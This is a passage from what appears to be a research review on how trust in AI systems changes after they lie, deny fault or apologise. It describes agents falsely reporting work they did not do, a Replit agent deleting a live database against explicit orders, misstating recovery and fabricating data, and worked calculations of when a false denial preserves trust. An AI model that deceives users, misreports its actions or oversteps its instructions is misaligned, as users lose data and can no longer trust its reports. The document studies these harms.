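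Other results are less favourable to denial. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which a robot that denied fault sometimes did worse than one that said nothing. Sebo and colleagues report that, in Kim and colleagues' research, people who learned that the accountant's denial was a lie trusted the accountant less than they would have after an apology.

Whether a false denial pays therefore depends on the chance that someone exposes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users' trust is 8 after a denial they believe, 6 after an admission, and 3 after a denial they discover to be false. If the probability of discovery is q, average trust after a denial is

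8(1 − q) + 3q = 8 − 5q

This is more than 6 when q is below 40%, so the assistant that blamed a corrupt file might do better to keep blaming the file if the user is unlikely to open it again. But the risk grows with each denial. If each has a 10% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one of five is discovered is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

### Mistakes that keep happening

An apology might work the first time but lose its effect when repeated. Esterwood and Robert, in *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), tested this with 100 people in a simulated warehouse. A robot fetched ten boxes, and the participant checked each serial number, earning points for loading a right box and losing points for loading a wrong one. The robot brought the wrong box at boxes 3, 6 and 9. After each mistake, it apologised, explained that the serial number had been wrong, promised to do better, denied the mistake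 or said nothing.

People's attitudes towards working with robots affected how well the replies worked, especially after the second mistake, and affected promises more than the other replies. Esterwood and Robert had expected promises and explanations to work well for people who already liked robots, since both let someone keep a good opinion of the robot despite the mistake.

These robots made errors rather than telling lies, so the results apply only indirectly to deception. But the denial, "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong," was false. Like the corrupt-file story, it shifts the blame without accusing anyone present. Participants could see from the serial number that the box was wrong, though they might still have blamed the display or the instructions the robot had received.

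Esterwood and Robert later compared the same four replies in an experiment with 240 people. The University of Michigan (2023) reports that people became less forgiving after several mistakes. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), no reply fully restored trust or belief in the robot's integrity. It adds that trust may not have had time to recover between the robot's repeated mistakes.

*Robot Broken Promise?* (2023) found that trust fell significantly more when a robot broke a promise to improve than when it only gave a general apology. Similarly, in Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game, a promise had little effect once the partner had already broken two earlier ones. A promise not to lie again would be especially risky for a language model, because the model may have no way to make sure it keeps the promise.

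People's beliefs about a robot's mind may help explain why the same apology works on some of them but not on others. In another experiment with the warehouse task, 400 people first rated how much they thought the robot could feel, such as pain or joy, and how much it could plan and act on intentions. In some groups, the robot made three mistakes and then apologised, made a promise or gave its false denial. Other groups had a silent robot or one that made no mistakes.

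Apologies and denials worked better with people who thought that the robot could have feelings. Among those who rated its capacity for feelings highly, both continued to work after several mistakes. Promises showed no clear link with this belief, and belief in the robot's intentions made no significant difference to how well any of the replies worked. One explanation is that an apology seems sincere only to people who think the robot could be sorry. The link with denials is less obvious, but people who consider a robot sincere may also be more willing to believe its excuses.

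The researchers did not control what people believed about the robot's mind, so these are only associations. People who credit a robot with feelings may be more trusting in other ways, although the analysis accounted for general trustfulness. If the link is causal, a designer could make both apologies and false denials more effective by leading people to believe that a robot has feelings, which would itself be deceptive if the robot has none.

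Attempts to repair trust have little effect on average. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert that combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared these attempts with saying nothing. Apologies and explanations did best, but Esterwood calls the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful."

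Esterwood and Robert reviewed earlier experiments and found three in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they made no difference and one in which they reduced it. A robot's apology can show concern, but it also confirms that the robot was at fault, so its effect on trust probably depends on whether people already knew that. After a lie, people are even more likely to learn of the fault from the apology.

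### Apologies from chatbots

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people which kinds of chatbot apology they preferred. Participants watched conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a fictional user, Alice. The chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to her because she was a woman, cited an article that did not exist, or gave the wrong time for a reservation. After Alice pointed out the problem, participants chose between two apologies.

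A rote apology was little more than "I'm sorry". An empathic apology focused on the harm to Alice and expressed regret, and an explanatory apology described how the mistake happened. All three came with the same correction, so that participants would judge the apology rather than the correction.

People generally preferred explanations, but they favoured the empathic apology after the biased career advice. They had no clear preference after the invented citation, even though they considered it serious. Ashktorab and colleagues attributed this to uncertainty. The invented citation also looks the most like a lie, because it has a plausible title, authors and page numbers. An empathic apology or an explanation may do little to reassure someone who suspects that a chatbot made up a source.

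Participants chose between apologies made to someone else and did not decide whether to use the chatbot again, so their preferences show what people consider a good apology but not whether it restores trust or reliance. The chatbot also corrected every mistake, which real chatbots do not always do.

Another problem is that users usually cannot check a language model's explanation for its lie. If the assistant in the spreadsheet example says that it invented the corrupt-file story to seem more competent, this could be the real reason or only a plausible answer. People who prefer apologies that include an explanation may therefore be preferring an explanation that the model made up.

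It is also unclear whether a chatbot can apologise at all. Ashktorab and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of a full apology. Among other things, the speaker should set out the facts, accept responsibility, name the wrong, commit to reform and be sincerely sorry. A language model can produce sentences that match many of these features. But commitment to reform and sincere regret require intentions and emotions that the model may not have, and writing an apology doesn't change how it will behave in the next conversation. Ashktorab and colleagues leave the question open and study "quasi-apologies", words that would count as an apology if a sincere person said them.

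Experiments in which a language model admits to a lie are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. Researchers usually reveal the deception themselves. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, participants unknowingly switched from an honest cybersecurity chatbot to one trained to give incorrect advice. They learned this only after answering the final questions, so the study did not measure trust after the disclosure. Smith and colleagues did ask participants to rate a manipulative model's advice again after revealing its instructions, but the model did not admit to the manipulation itself.

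It matters who reveals the lie, because a model that confesses may earn some credit for giving the user bad news about itself, but not if a researcher or a newspaper exposes it first. The driving experiment cannot settle this, because it had no group that learned of the deception from someone else. It compared people who heard about the deception from the robot with people who could still believe in a malfunction. A new experiment could have the same model tell everyone the same lie, and then either admit it without being asked, admit it when challenged, or deny it until somebody else produces proof. Participants would then decide whether to pay to check the model's answer to a new question.

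### Restoring trust and deserving it

A reply can restore trust without making the machine more trustworthy. In the driving experiment, the bare "I'm sorry" did best because it let people assume that the robot had malfunctioned, although it had lied just as much as the robots that admitted lying. If its users trusted it more as a result, they knew less about the risk of another lie, and their trust was probably less well calibrated.

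A machine's words alone are weak evidence because it gives up almost nothing by saying them. *From Apology to Action* (2026) raises this problem for AI agents that play strategic games with one another. An agent may apologise after a bad outcome and then act inconsistently with the apology. An agent that has cooperated may even apologise when it has done nothing wrong, perhaps to influence its opponent's next move.

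As in the earlier calculation for trust games, an apology is evidence of honesty only if honest systems are more likely than dishonest ones to apologize. Any language model can write "I'm sorry" when a user complains. If honest and dishonest systems do so equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the apology should not change the user's estimate of the odds that the system is honest.

An admission can be better evidence of honesty if the user would not otherwise have discovered the lie. In the earlier example, a lie reduced the odds of honesty from 9 to 0.09. Suppose that after such a lie, a basically honest system would volunteer the truth half the time and a dishonest one 5% of the time. The honest system is ten times as likely to admit the lie, so an admission raises the odds to 0.9, the same as if the player had taken the falsehood for an error. If the user has already opened the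 file and found it intact, both kinds of system might admit the lie, and the admission would be very weak evidence of honesty.

Users would still have to know how often dishonest systems confess. A system could admit to small lies to make larger ones more believable, and if many systems did this, an unprompted admission would be much weaker evidence of honesty.

Behaviour after a lie is harder to fake than an apology or explanation. In the delivery study, a successful delivery restored low trust with a probability of 0.21, about twice that of the best explanation. However, successful deliveries show competence, and a user who has caught an assistant lying needs evidence of honesty, which requires statements the user can check. The assistant that blamed a corrupt file could show the error message from its own crash, and do the same the next time it fails, so that the user can compare what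 it says with what happened.

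## Surveys and use outside the laboratory

People who use commercial AI products have their own work at stake and can usually stop using the product, so their experiences help show whether experimental results carry over to everyday use. Unlike researchers who stage a lie, however, these users often don't know whether the AI lied or when.

### What ChatGPT users did after misleading answers

In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people in the UK and the US who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and thought it had given them deceptive answers. After such answers, 54.1% kept using ChatGPT, 38.6% cut back and 7.3% stopped. The last figure is probably too low, because anyone who had quit more than six months earlier could not take part.

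Zhan and colleagues studied what they call banal deception, in which a system gives people false or misleading information without any intent to deceive. About 54% of respondents had received oversimplified answers, 47% outdated ones and 40% factual errors, while 16% reported made-up stories. (The paper's summary gives 42% for outdated answers, but its count of 104 people works out to 47%.) Most of these answers were probably not lies, since an outdated answer is usually an error and an oversimplified one may not be false.

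The researchers interviewed 12 respondents in early 2024, and nine said that ChatGPT did not deceive people intentionally. "It hasn't lied to me," one of them said. "I take it as incompetence." The survey therefore mostly shows how people respond to a system they consider unreliable. Users who thought it had lied to them might have been more likely to stop using it.

People's continued use of ChatGPT was closely linked to how worthwhile they found it. Continued use had no significant direct link to how often they thought ChatGPT deceived them, although people who reported frequent deception also found it less worthwhile. Those who checked every answer tended to cut back, perhaps because checking took up the time ChatGPT saved. Women and people who knew less about language models also cut back more, but these links narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

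The interviews suggest that people often cut back selectively. Eight of the 12 used ChatGPT less for the kind of task it had got wrong, and one of them went back to Google. Three others used it as before because they gave it only simple tasks, where they could easily spot a falsehood. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT for references but still uses it to draft emails could truthfully say in a survey that they kept using it, so the 54.1% may include people who rely on it less.

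Four interviewees trusted ChatGPT less after it gave inaccurate answers. Three came to trust it more as they discovered its advantages, including two who had trusted it little at first. Its usefulness seems to have increased their trust despite the misleading answers.

Greater caution did not always protect people. Most interviewees decided whether to check an answer based on how much was at stake. Only one, a solicitor, checked almost everything, and even he admitted that he would accept an answer outside his own field as true.

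### Agents that report work they did not do

People can read a chatbot's answer before they use it, but when an AI agent carries out a task itself, for example by editing files, the user may know what it did only from the agent's own report.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about how agents had carried out tasks. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 failures and sorted them into 23 types. In 10.3% of the failures, the agent had misreported its own actions. This is a share of the failures people chose to post about, not of all tasks agents carried out.

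In one example that Mittal and colleagues based on real posts, a user asks an agent to create a file and correct three others. The agent reports success, but the new file is empty and the other three are unchanged. When the user objects, the agent insists that it made the edits. The user redoes the work by hand and then has to recheck everything else the agent reported in that session. As in the corrupt-file story, the false report could be a lie or an error, and the researchers did not try to distinguish the two.

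They then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents in July and August 2026. Each person read about five types of failure and said whether they had experienced it. They rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterwards. People who had not experienced a failure gave the answers they would expect to give if it happened to them. The table shows how their ratings differed from those of people who had experienced it:

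| Rating from 1 to 5 | Not experienced but plausible | Not experienced and implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | 0.60 higher | 0.84 higher |
| Ease of noticing | 0.48 lower | 0.34 lower (not significant) |
| Willingness to delegate again | 0.87 lower | 0.98 lower |

People who had experienced a failure were much more willing to delegate again than people who had only imagined one. Mittal and colleagues compare this to a known pattern in risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to one they have experienced. They also suggest that experienced users had learned practical ways to deal with failures.

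Another possible reason is that the researchers recruited only people who still used agents often. Someone who gave up on agents after a false report would not have been in the sample. The failures people had experienced may also have been milder than the ones they imagined. The gap is therefore good evidence that current users tolerate failures, but weaker evidence that experiencing a failure makes people more tolerant.

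These comparisons combine all 23 types of failure. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, too few to reliably compare experienced and imagined false reports of completed work. Participants considered such reports serious but hard to notice. The clearest deterrent to delegating again was an agent that bypassed security controls. Willingness to delegate after this failure averaged 2.14, about 0.9 points lower than after the others.

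Users tended to respond to false reports and other misrepresentations by checking the agent's work by hand. They therefore relied on it less, even if they delegated as many tasks as before.

The survey also shows that people easily forget failures. When first asked for an example, without any prompting, only 36 of the 73 respondents described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, although it was familiar to 13 of the 16 people who rated it. A survey that only asks people whether an AI system has ever misled them will probably miss many cases.

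### Which robot lies people accept

If people react more strongly to imagined failures than to real ones, surveys about fictional lies may exaggerate how much a lie would change behaviour. Such surveys can still show which lies people find acceptable. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, had 498 people each read one of three stories, which they based on Danaher's three types of robot deception:

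| Type of deception | What the robot does | How people judged it |
|---|---|---|
| External state | Tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her husband, who is dead, will be home soon | Generally approved |
| Hidden state | Secretly films a guest while it cleans a holiday home | The least approved and most deceptive |
| Superficial state | Tells a co-worker that it will be sore after carrying a couch | Not approved, but about as deceptive as the lie about the husband |

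The ratings support Danaher's view that hiding a capacity is the most serious type of deception. But the stories also differ in motive and harm, since one robot spares a woman grief and another spies on a guest. Lying to the same woman to sell her medicine would also be external state deception, but people would surely judge it more harshly. The assistant that blames a corrupt file is protecting itself, so people's approval of the lie that spares the woman grief does not extend to it.

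People who read about the hidden camera often blamed others besides the robot, especially its designers. In Zhan and colleagues' survey, half of the respondents held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible for misleading answers, 21% ChatGPT itself, and 10% users. Someone who blames the software may be willing to try the next version, but someone who blames the company may distrust its other products too.

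Rosero and colleagues measured approval and perceived deceptiveness, but not trust or reliance. The woman's daughter might approve of the robot's answer about her father and still not believe the robot when it reports that her mother has taken her pills. Similarly, people in Levine and Schweitzer's experiments trusted kind liars with money but were more likely to check their claims. Disapproval also may not change behaviour. The guest in the second story cannot cancel the booking, so he might stay the night even if he discovered the camera and was furious.

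People may become attached to a robot even if they consider it deceptive. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (2020), a field study with older adults, 21% of participants thought a robot's displays of emotion were deceptive. All of these participants had medium or high scores for attachment to the robot. The researchers had deliberately kept the displays mild, so people might react differently to a robot that used stronger emotions to influence them.

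### Acting without permission

An agent can also lose trust by doing something its user did not want, whether or not it is honest about what it did. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, use the term "delegation regret" for people's unhappiness that an agent acted without asking, even though it did the job well. In their study, 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send email.

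In one task, OpenClaw wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 students said the lack of a preview was a risk. Their trust averaged 3.10 out of 5 for this task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the others. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65, compared with at most 2.85 for the other tasks.

The task was to draft and send the email, so OpenClaw had not lied or disobeyed. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the message. The students also rated this task the least successful, so the quality of the email may explain some of the lower trust.

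In another task, which came closer to deception, OpenClaw planned a schedule and also saved it as a file without telling the students. Eight of the 20 were surprised to find the file, and one complained that the agent had failed to mention it. But average trust for this task was 3.85, about the same as for the tasks without such a surprise. The omission was harmless, and the students may have seen it as an oversight.

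None of the students ruled out using OpenClaw, though nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks. An agent that hides an unauthorised action both exceeds its authority and deceives the user, and these results suggest that exceeding its authority could reduce trust even without the deception.

### The agent that deleted a database

Both problems occurred in a July 2025 incident on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. The agent still deleted a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies.

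The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin questioned it, but falsely told him that he could not recover the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. Lemkin also said that the agent had fabricated reports and user data, according to SFist (2025).

The false statement about recovery may have been an error rather than deception. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have lacked information showing that recovery was possible. Lemkin considered both explanations. But missing documentation would not explain the fabricated data.

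Lemkin's behaviour did not match his words. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that he vowed never to trust Replit again. He told Fortune that all AIs "lie", and that if it happened again he would challenge the agent's claim instead of relying on it.

Lemkin still went on to use Replit heavily. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, he describes five apps already in public use. He also warns that agents "will lie to make you happy" and advises people to test everything themselves. Testing and quality checks took up about 60% of the month he recommends setting aside for an app, although ordinary bugs would require much of this work anyway. SaaStr later reported more than ten apps with over 750,000 uses. Lemkin eventually took a break of several months, but SaaStr says the tools had improved by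 then.

Lemkin therefore used the agent more after the incident but believed its reports less. His trust would seem fully recovered if measured by how many apps he built, but lastingly reduced if measured by how often he accepted a report without testing it. The second measure is better because a lie should affect belief more directly than use. His new caution probably also brought his trust closer to the agent's actual reliability.

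He was an unusual customer. He writes about AI tools for business founders. Replit's chief executive promised him a refund, and he later presented what he had learned to Replit's team. An ordinary user who lost a database might have received less help and had less reason to return.

The product had also changed. Within 72 hours, Replit announced that it would separate development work from live data, make lost data easier to restore and give the agent access to the company's documentation. These changes could have brought Lemkin back by making the agent seem less risky to use, even if he trusted it no more than before.

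A similar accident shows how a user may react when the AI has made no false statement. Fortune (2026) reports that a developer named Grigorev let an AI agent make changes to his website, and the agent deleted a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the software to misidentify what it could safely delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud service, blamed himself for relying on the agent too much, and still praised AI assistants for saving time.

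Both men lost a database, got it back and concluded that they should check more. Grigorev blamed his own decision to remove safety checks, whereas Lemkin at first blamed Replit. But Lemkin's agent had also ignored explicit orders, which could explain his anger even without its false statements.

### What Replit's growth can and cannot show

The incident attracted a lot of publicity, but Replit's business kept growing. According to TechCrunch's *Replit hits $3B valuation on $150 million annualized revenue*, the company's annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at the current rate) was $100 million in June 2025. Replit (2025) put it at $150 million in September, two months after the incident. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that it reached $300 million at the end of 2025 and $525 million in April 2026.

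These figures rule out a collapse in demand but not a substantial loss of customers. Suppose the incident drove away customers who would have brought in 5% of September's revenue. Revenue would have been about $158 million without the incident instead of $150 million, and the public would have seen a large increase either way.

Revenue is also a poor measure of reliance. Replit charges partly by how much people use its agents, so a few heavy users can make up for many who leave. A distrustful customer who has the agent redo or recheck its work could pay more. Many customers may never have heard about the incident.

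Cancellations would be more informative, especially if a researcher compared Replit's with those at a similar company before and after July 2025. A larger rise at Replit would suggest that it lost customers because of the incident. But people who read about the incident may also have become warier of rival agents, which would make Replit's loss look smaller than it was. The comparison also could not separate the effect of the false statements from the effects of the deletion and the disobedience.

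### Why use can grow while trust falls

Mittal and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to the agent rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August. This increase does not show that people trust agents more or that they do not mind false reports.

Convenience can outweigh distrust, as it did for the ChatGPT users who kept using a tool they knew to be unreliable. Employers also influence use. A clinical researcher interviewed by Zhan and colleagues said his company had built its own version of ChatGPT and encouraged staff to use it for work. People may also keep using an agent because they have no good alternative, whereas the interviewee who went back to Google had one. Others may return because the agent has improved and makes fewer mistakes.

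Repeated surveys cannot easily separate these influences from the effect of lies, partly because the people who use a product change from year to year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people use an assistant and rate their trust in it at 7 out of 10 on average. A year later, 50 more have joined because their employers require it, and their average rating is 4. The new average is

(100 × 7 + 50 × 4) / 150 = 6

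Use has grown by half and average trust has fallen by a point, although nobody has changed their mind or discovered a lie.

A survey of current users can miss a loss of trust if the users who lost it have left. If 100 users rate their trust in an assistant at 7, and 20 of them then catch it lying, lower their ratings to 2 and leave, the average among the remaining 80 is still 7. The average for all 100 has fallen to 6. The surveys of ChatGPT users and agent users both left out people who had stopped using these products.

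Following the same people over time, including those who leave, would solve this problem, but people who check an assistant's work would still be more likely to discover its lies. A survey could therefore find that people who have caught an assistant lying are more cautious than others, even if catching the lie did not make them more cautious.

A company that discovers false reports in its own records could avoid this problem. It would tell every affected customer that the agent had not finished the work, and tell a randomly chosen half that the agent's log had recorded the failure before the agent reported success. Both groups would have suffered the same loss and learned of the false report from the company. If the customers who were told about the log then checked the agent's work or cancelled more often than the others, the difference would be the effect of learning that the report was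 not an honest mistake.
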